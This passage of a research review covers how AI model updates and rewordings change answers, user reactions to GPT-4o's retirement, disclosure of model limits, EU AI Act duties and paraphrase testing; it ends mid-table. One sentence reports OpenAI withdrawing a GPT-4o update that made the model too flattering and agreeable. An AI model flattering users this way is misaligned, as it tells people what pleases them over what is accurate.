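People leave most of what they want out of a request, and models often supply it anyway. For example, a traveller who asks for an itinerary may also get a reminder about visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently models still do this after an update. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. A program or a language model then checked each output against all of the task's requirements, including the unstated ones.

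In 41.1% of cases, the models met a requirement at least 98% of the time without being told to. They were best at formatting requirements and worst at those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather.

Across three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of requirements when the prompt left them out, almost twice the rate when it stated them. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

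Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because the models then followed each one less reliably, with drops of up to 19%. Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for ordinary users than for developers, because ordinary users usually need only one good answer. That holds for a single request, but someone who asks for a travel plan every few months and has come to count on the visa reminder needs consistent answers, as a developer does, and has no tests to catch a change. A missing reminder is also hard to notice when the rest of the answer is good.

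### Training for fewer flips

MUSCLE, a method that Echterhoff and colleagues developed at Apple, is for companies that adapt a general model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the general model changes, the company has to train a new adapter, and some right answers become wrong even if the training procedure stays the same. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a test of everyday language understanding barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong.

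MUSCLE trains the new adapter further on the same task. For each token in the training text, it checks whether the adapter's most probable token is correct. If it is, training pulls the adapter's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version. Otherwise, training pulls them towards those of the old version, which may have predicted the token correctly. This selective rule limits a problem Bansal and colleagues had found, that a classifier trained to imitate its predecessor copied its mistakes. In one comparison, imitating the old version for every token reduced flips by 26%, while the selective rule reduced them by 34%.

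The largest reduction in flips was 41%, for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. But the extra training also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, which means about a quarter fewer errors overall. Some of the reduction in flips therefore comes from higher accuracy rather than greater consistency with the earlier model.

The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. Microsoft's Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the school maths problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve. Making its successor more compatible with it lowered the successor's accuracy by 3 points and removed hardly any flips.

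Echterhoff and colleagues also count a change from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. This is reasonable in principle, since a user who knows that a model always forgets to convert miles to kilometres can correct it every time. But the researchers didn't test their method on people, so its effect on users is still an assumption.

### Sending risky questions back

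Customers can't retrain a model they don't own, but they might be able to predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a program could compute for each question as it came in. One is the new version's confidence in its own answer. Others come from comparing the two versions, such as how much less probability the old version assigns to the new version's answer.

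No single sign worked best on every task. Confidence was best for multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while comparisons between versions helped more often with harder maths and code. On MMLU-Pro, confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a preserved answer 82–85% of the time, but only among questions the old version was already known to have answered correctly. In practice nobody knows which questions those are, and on the full set the figure fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

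Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This repairs some flips but also loses correct answers that only the new version gives. In three trials using comparisons between versions, accuracy fell by 0.3 points, stayed the same and rose by 1.8 points. The rise amounts to three more correct programs out of 164, and they had chosen the warning signs after seeing which ones worked.

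All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the results may not carry over to today's leading systems. The comparisons also require keeping the old version running and having access to both models' internal probabilities.

### The end of GPT-4o

All of this research measures models. The best-documented case of an update that upset people is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to date the switch to GPT-5 to 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time, but people protested and it brought the model back within days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), OpenAI restored it for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty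 of notice" before any future retirement.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming and had preferred the model's warmth, but that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the percentage is of all users, its base includes people on free accounts, who couldn't have chosen GPT-4o.

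The first removal set off a protest under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as work built around the model, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion or friend. The groups overlap, with 6.3% of posts expressing both.

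The percentages describe a protest, so they don't measure how common either feeling was among ChatGPT's users. People who liked GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to post under a hashtag demanding the old model back. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each. Sampling and coding make a large difference too. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) used a broader search to collect 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 38% of the English posts and 78% of the Japanese ones. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts covers eight months, but it relies on the same hashtag as Lai's and so has the same bias.

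The practical losses are the closest to negative flips. Users described learning the model's quirks, writing prompts that suited it and building routines around its output. One creative professional called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Such losses may fade as people adapt, since people in Jahani and colleagues' experiment adjusted their prompts to a better image generator within a few attempts. But someone with a deadline that week would have had to adapt at once, and nobody measured how much work users lost or for how long.

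Losing a companion is a different harm that doesn't depend on accuracy. Even if GPT-5 had answered every question better and had a compatibility score of 1.0, it could still have distressed someone who felt that a friend was gone.

The posts can't show whether anyone made worse decisions after the switch, because people who accept a wrong answer usually don't know it's wrong. Some users may even have made better decisions, including some who missed the old model's agreeableness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering and agreeable, and the company later presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Other users may have kept trusting ChatGPT with tasks that GPT-5 did worse.

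Such complaints have continued. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that the model's fans considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

### Changes without a new model

A service can also get worse while the model's name stays the same. Between August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving poorer answers. Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet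 4 model in the worst hour. Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice.

In spring 2026, the company had to explain a second decline, this time in its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three product changes:

- On 4 March, the tool's default "effort" setting went from high to medium, which made responses faster but slightly less intelligent. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April.
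- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so it seemed forgetful.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to keep text between its actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more.

The last change added a couple of sentences to the company's own instructions, which come before the user's text in the prompt, and lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, and Anthropic found the drop only when it ran broader tests after complaints. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like random variation to outsiders.

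These accounts are unusually detailed, but they cover only one company's own mistakes, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen elsewhere. They do weaken the assumption that a model will keep behaving the same way as long as the user doesn't change models. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked.

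### Pinned versions, overlap and notice

Developers who use a model through a company's programming interface (API) can often choose between a general name, which moves to newer versions, and a dated version that stays fixed. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains the difference for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Choosing the fixed version, known as pinning, would have protected developers from the unannounced GPT-3.5 update that worsened results from the short instruction. It would also have let them keep using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose text was easier to skim, for over two years.

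Pinning only postpones the change, though. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists that version of GPT-4o among the models that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026, along with versions that customers had trained further. Some versions can't be pinned at all. According to Wu, OpenAI's last dated GPT-4o is from November 2024, so nobody can pin the later one that many of the protesters had been using.

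People who use a chatbot rather than the API mostly depend on how much notice they get:

| Model | Withdrawn from | Date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |

The dates for GPT-4.5 and o3 come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and those for Claude come from oaoage's Japanese list of model retirements, *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*. OpenAI gave business and education customers extra time, until 3 April 2026, to use GPT-4o in chatbots they had customized, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

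Notice is most useful when both versions are available during the notice period, because users can then send the same request to each and compare the answers. Naito recommends short overlaps, with a public record of what has changed. No experiment seems to have compared overlaps of different lengths, but the right length must depend on how often somebody does the task. In ninety days, a user could test a weekly report about twelve times but might have no chance to test an annual tax return. Notice alone may also do little to change what users do. Anthropic told Claude Code users about the lower effort setting and made it easier to change, yet most kept the default.

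Keeping every old model indefinitely would be expensive. Storing the files is a small part of the cost, since Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies rarely delete retired models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, the larger costs are support, evaluation, safety monitoring and computing capacity. Much of that work is the same for a thousand users as for a million, so the cost per user rises as people leave. Old models can also have known safety problems that newer ones have fixed.

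Users also lose something by keeping an older model. Someone who kept Qwen2 to protect the 45 maths problems that Qwen2.5 got wrong would have given up the 166 that Qwen2.5 newly solved. Reversing an update can also break more than the update did. In the experiment with search results, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of judgments from right to wrong, and moving back turned 21.8% from right to wrong.

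Pinning a model version therefore makes the most sense for users who have checked that a particular task works, repeat it often and would be harmed by a new error. A company that sorts insurance claims with a fixed prompt is one example, and it can run its own tests before it switches. Someone who asks a chatbot about something different every day will usually do better with the newer model.

When Google withdraws Gemini 2.5 Flash from its API on 1 December 2026, it will automatically redirect requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to oaoage's list. This keeps customers' software running, which is what most of them want, but it also prevents the error that would have made somebody investigate. If the insurance company missed the announcement, it could go on sorting claims with a model it had never tested.

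## Does telling people about an AI's limits improve what they rely on?

Even a customer who reads every retirement notice learns little about whether the next answer will be right. Companies also disclose their models' limits in documents, warnings, confidence ratings and training. It matters whether users can learn anything from each of these about their current request.

| Disclosure | What a user can learn | Does it vary with the request? |
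|---|---|---|
| A document such as a system card | How often the model succeeds on standard tests | No |
| A general warning in the product | That any answer may be wrong | No |
| Confidence attached to one answer | How likely that answer is to be right, if the rating is sound | Yes |
| Training on where the system fails | Which requests to check | Only if users can recognize them |

### Documents

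A system card is a report a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, test results and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A document can describe this kind of limit well because the limit depends on the subject, and users know what subject they are asking about.

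Test scores are less useful for a single request, because they don't show the reader which answer to distrust. Suppose a card reported that 3% of rephrasings fail after the original wording has succeeded, which is roughly GPT-5's rate on checkable instructions. A reader could work out that it takes about 33 checks to find one such failure, and decide whether to bother. For the hypothetical Model B, which fails on 22% of new wordings after a success, it would take four or five.

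A card also describes one version of a model under particular settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June and lists corrections from two days later. One corrected the "effort" setting at which Fable 5 did best on a test called Vending-Bench from "max" to "high". Few users would guess that the highest setting wasn't the best. Anthropic published the card for version 5.1 twelve weeks after the first card.

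### Warnings on every answer

A notice that an AI can make mistakes applies equally to its right and wrong answers, but it might still prompt people to think harder. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

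Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

Someone who follows 60% of an AI's good advice and 40% of its bad advice follows good advice at 1.5 times the rate of bad. If a warning lowers those shares to 45% and 30%, the ratio is still 1.5, so the person has become more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad.

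The reminder raised the ratio on the logic questions, but the other two methods in the study did not do so reliably. One highlighted words that the model had given a low probability, and the other left people to work out the final answer from the advice. No method improved the ratio on the jar task, and none significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

A common objection to such warnings is that people stop noticing them. This experiment couldn't test that, because each person saw the reminder at most four times in a session of about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade with long use, as people learn to ignore a reminder that keeps appearing for no reason.

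Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice, some with a disclaimer. Moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5 on average even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.4 for the bold one, so the ratings can't have measured its influence very well. In their comments, some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. So a warning could have the opposite of its intended effect, much as an update notice can raise trust by itself.

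### Confidence that users can't see

Disclosing a model's confidence is the most promising way to warn users about failures that depend on wording, because a developer can calculate it for the exact prompt a user has sent. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared this hidden confidence with people's confidence after reading the model's answer in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*).

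The team used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o for trivia. For the exam questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, relative to the other options. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability of "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

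One measure was calibration error. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose half of a person's estimates average 90% but only 60% of those answers are right, and the other half average 70% but only 50% are right. The error is ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25 percentage points. For all three models, people's estimates had a much larger error than the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. On the exam questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated how many answers were right.

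The other measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. The team spread the questions across the models' confidence levels, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone used to a chatbot that is right more often would have guessed too high for that reason alone. This matters less for the AUC, which depends only on how people rank right answers against wrong ones.

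In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with phrases like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind gave only the answer and the level of certainty. The 179 participants were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain or the explanation was longer. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures how well they did this, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. If two wordings of a request produce a long answer and a short one, a user might well trust the long one for no good reason.

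Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments where the participant had happened to see a matching phrase, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with low confidence. Among these judgments, both gaps narrowed for all three models. Participants had seen all three levels of certainty regardless of the model's confidence, although UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the study describes the phrases as linked to that confidence. They therefore had no chance to learn that the phrases were reliable. People who used a matched system for weeks might pay more attention to the phrases, or might stop noticing them.

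Matching also didn't help people answer the exam questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They had become better at recognizing doubtful answers but couldn't supply better ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores similarly improved people's calibration but not their decisions.

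### "I'm not sure, but…"

Expressions of doubt should be more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from an AI, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

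People who saw first-person doubts gave the right answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never expressed doubt. People who saw doubts phrased in general terms were right 67.9% of the time, but that improvement over the no-doubt group wasn't statistically significant. People without any AI did best, at 74.2%, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

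The table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| People's accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| General group, answer without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| General group, answer with doubt | 83% | 48% |

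These exploratory results have wide margins of error, but they suggest that first-person doubts made people warier of the AI in general, since this group also followed fewer of the wrong answers that expressed no doubt. Even when a wrong answer began with a first-person doubt, about half the participants still got the question wrong.

The researchers placed the doubts at random, so they said nothing about whether an answer was right. Extra caution pays off only if the AI is wrong often enough. Let g be the gain in accuracy that a doubt brings on wrong answers and l the loss on right ones. Adding a random doubt helps if the AI's error rate is above

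l / (g + l).

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by 8.4 points where its answer was wrong and fell by 3.0 points where it was right. Doubts placed at random would therefore break even at an AI error rate of 3.0/11.4, or about 26%. For the general version, the break-even rate is about 43%. Today's best models have far lower error rates on many everyday tasks, so random doubts would do more harm than good there. The comparison between groups is more favorable to random doubts, since people in the first-person group did no worse overall when the AI was right. Still, an accurate model's doubts need to appear mostly on its wrong answers.

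People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the AI in future, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no doubts. A company that had its AI express doubts honestly could therefore lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

How much people rely on an answer also depends on the exact phrase used to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on it 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's", although most speakers would use those two phrases interchangeably. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

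*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people take a plain statement as a confident one. Leaving out any mention of confidence therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

### Percentages, labels and coloured words

More detail about a model's confidence doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions much like those in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no scores.

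Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The red highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% without scores. The scores for each step reduced how often people clicked on links to check, from 56% of the questions to 32%. People may feel that an argument divided into steps has already been examined.

Part of the problem was that the scores weren't very good. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods without selecting for quality, and language models' stated confidence is often high even when their answers are wrong. Another weakness is that the red highlighting shows how probable each word was, not whether the claim is true. A word can be improbable just because several synonyms would have fitted.

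The largest recent experiment found that signs of confidence can change people's judgments even when they are uninformative. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot exchange about gardening, physics or medicine, with either a right or a wrong answer. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

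These participants gave answers labeled high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a meaningless label changed people's judgments about as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects were small. The effect of the type of label on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, which is understandable because they no longer needed an estimate.

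Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, and others as the share of the answer that is accurate or comes from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had "double-checked", so they wouldn't need to, and a high score would therefore lead that user to skip a check that could catch a mistake.

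### When confidence depends on the wording

A model's stated confidence can change even when its answer doesn't. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When the researchers instructed it to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but added, as a reason for doubt, that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

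In that case the researchers' instructions changed the stated confidence, but a user's phrasing might do the same. Someone who writes "I'm fairly sure it's velocity, right?" could get a more confident reply than someone who asks neutrally. Signals inside the model can be a better guide than its stated confidence, as Dong and colleagues found, but those signals can also change with the wording.

A model's confidence is useful to users if it is lower for the wordings that fail. It can mislead them if it stays the same when correctness changes, or if it varies between wordings that are equally likely to be answered correctly. Suppose Model B, which fails two wordings of every task, reports 80% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero because it is right 80% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help users tell which wordings fail.

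We can't tell from Steyvers and colleagues' results whether real models do better than this. Their AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 compare answers to different questions, so the models may only have been less confident on harder questions. A more direct test would ask each question in ten wordings and compare the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers to the same question. If the AUC were still well above 0.5, a confidence label could warn people about a bad wording. If it fell to about 0.5, the label would help only with hard questions, which users can often recognize without it.

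### Teaching people where an AI fails

A company can teach people in advance which requests to check, instead of labelling each answer. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes doing this with rules in ordinary language. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) looks at content moderation. Conditional delegation means deciding beforehand which kinds of case the AI may handle alone. For instance, a moderator might let a program remove comments that contain certain slurs but personally review anything that could be sarcasm.

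Rules of this kind suit an AI that fails on recognizable tasks. The hypothetical Model A always fails the same two tasks out of ten, so the rule "do these two yourself" would prevent every error. No rule about tasks would help with Model B, because it fails some wordings of all ten. A list of its 20 failing prompts would be accurate, but users couldn't tell from it whether a new wording would fail. Real failures that depend on wording are just as hard to put into a rule.

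Training could still teach users habits that make failures rarer, such as including a worked example in the prompt. In Qin and colleagues' tests, models were less sensitive to wording when the prompt included one. Users can add an example without knowing which wordings fail.

Lessons about an AI's specific failures may no longer apply after an update. In the game with Marvin, what workers had learned about its errors still helped them avoid mistakes after a compatible update but not after an incompatible one. Good training would make people more like the doctor who knew exactly when to override her AI, so a new version could also hurt them more.

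Advice on phrasing can also go out of date, because the best prompt for a task can change between model versions, as it did in Ma and colleagues' study. Training materials therefore need to state which version they describe, and someone has to retest the advice whenever the model changes.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It also requires their instructions for use to state how accurate they are and how the provider measured this. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the systems' limits, including known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect their accuracy.

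These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The instructions are for the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its work. A bank that buys software to assess loan applicants would receive them, but the applicants wouldn't. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit and exam marking, so most everyday chatbot use falls outside it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act applies worldwide to companies that place AI on the EU market.

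None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier. It moves their start date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 15. For high-risk AI built into other products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

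Danish Standards says the delay is partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply. Neither article mentions paraphrases, so those standards could determine how much the duties help with failures that depend on wording. A provider could report 95% accuracy from a test that used one wording per question. If it had also tested paraphrases and found failures, it would have to disclose them as a known circumstance. If it had never tested paraphrases, it could say it knew of no failures, and a regulator would have to argue that they were foreseeable.

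## Can testing and training make an AI's answers consistent across wordings?

A provider can only report failures that depend on wording if it has looked for them. Suppose a shoe shop wants to test a chatbot that answers customers' questions about returns. (The shop and its results are invented.) It could work through these steps:

1. Collect real questions from the chatbot's records, such as "How long do I have to return these shoes?"
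2. Write several paraphrases of each question, or have a language model write them.
3. Check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning and the correct answer. "What's the deadline for exchanging these shoes?" sounds like a paraphrase, but the shop might allow longer for exchanges than for refunds.
4. Send each wording several times. If one wording always gets "30 days" and another always gets "14 days", the wording is to blame. If both get a mixture, at least part of the problem is randomness.
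5. Score correctness and agreement separately.
6. When an update arrives, send the same prompts to the new version and list the negative flips.

The table shows why the shop needs two scores. The correct answer is 30 days. Agreement is the share of wordings that get the most common answer.

| | Answers to four wordings | Correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30, 30, 30 and 14 days | 75% | 75% |
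| New version | 14, 14, 14 and 14 days | 0% | 100% |

A shop that measured only agreement would install the new version and tell every customer the wrong deadline.

If no one checks that paraphrases keep the original meaning, faulty ones make a model look less consistent than it is. For *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) used prompt templates that people had written for public datasets and had to remove some by hand. One template asked "What is this question asking for?", followed by "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and expected the answer "other location", a category no model could guess without seeing the list it came from. Other templates changed the task, for instance from completing a sentence to naming its topic.

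### Checks without an answer key

The shop knows its own returns policy, but testers often have no list of correct answers. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as especially common with language models.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed testing a program whose answers are hard to verify by running it again on a related input and checking that the two outputs are consistent. In one of their examples, a faulty program for finding the shortest route between two points in a network reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a. In a large network, nobody could easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from a to c must be the same. The distances from c to a point along the shortest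 route, and from that point to a, must also add up to the total. Running the program on these related journeys exposes the fault without anyone knowing the right distance.

Testers at the time usually learned nothing more from a test once the program had passed it. Chen and colleagues used passed tests as the starting point for new ones, which is also what a paraphrase test does with a request that has worked once. If f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, the rule to check is:

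if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂).

If an AI gives conflicting answers to two wordings of a question, at least one answer is wrong, provided that the wordings mean the same thing and the question has a single right answer. Matching answers don't show that the AI is right, because both could be wrong.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues built a similar check into CheckList, a method for testing language software that they introduced in 2020 in *Beyond accuracy*. Testers list the abilities a model should have and write tests for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types:

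- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output alone. Paraphrase tests belong here.
- A directional expectation test changes the input so that the output should move in a known direction. Adding "and then the soles fell off" to a shoe review, for example, shouldn't make a program rate the review as more positive.

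A team responsible for a commercial program that detects sentiment had already tested it extensively, but found new bugs using the CheckList method. In another study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

These checks also raise false alarms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but when the team examined 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real errors by the model. In one real error, GPT-4 had to decide whether a text implied that a man was performing. It correctly answered that the text left this open, since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that the text implied he was performing.

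The 36 rules that Cho and colleagues tested covered other kinds of change besides paraphrasing, so the 18% isn't a failure rate for paraphrases. They also kept the instructions fixed and changed only the text that the model had to analyse, whereas a chatbot user rewords everything. With so many false alarms, somebody needs to check the failures before counting them. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that helps by listing the pairs of inputs that broke a rule.

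### How many wordings are enough?

Any test covers only a sample of the possible wordings. If a share f of all wordings fails and a tester picks k of them independently, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If an AI fails on 5% of the possible wordings of a question, a tester who tries ten wordings at random has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one failure. The tester would need to try 59 wordings to raise that chance to 95%.

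| Share of wordings that fail | Chance that ten wordings reveal a failure | Wordings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

Ten passes in a row are weak evidence of reliability. Even if an AI failed on 26% of wordings, a tester who tried ten would see all of them pass about one time in twenty.

The formula also assumes that each wording succeeds or fails independently of the others, and paraphrases often don't. Suppose the ten paraphrases are two sentences, each in five versions that differ by a few synonyms and succeed or fail together. The tester has in effect tried two wordings, so the chance of finding a failure drops from 40% to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. Wordings that differ in structure, length and order should reveal more failures, as should wordings from many different customers.

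Real wordings also show which failures matter. A chatbot that fails on a wording used by a third of its customers has a serious problem, while a failure on a phrase nobody uses does no harm. A test that weights every paraphrase equally can miss this difference.

Thorough testing also requires many answers. Sending 59 wordings five times each takes 295 answers per question, or 59,000 for 200 questions. The shop could instead send five wordings of each question once, for 1,000 answers, and still get a reasonable estimate of the average failure rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will usually be within about 1.4 points when wordings fail independently, and within about 3 points when all five wordings of a question either pass or fail together. The shop could use this estimate to detect a large difference between two chatbots, but not to guarantee that any particular question is safe.

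### Agreement as a sign of correctness

An answer that stays the same across several rewordings of a question seems more trustworthy than one that changes. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this idea on 16 models. They measured how much a model's answers agreed when they repeated the same prompt, and when they paraphrased it. They also proposed a new measure, which compares 30 answers to the original prompt with 30 answers to prompts that have a harmless sentence added in front. In one example, they put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

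The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, as an AUC averaged over the models. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | Harmless sentence added | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
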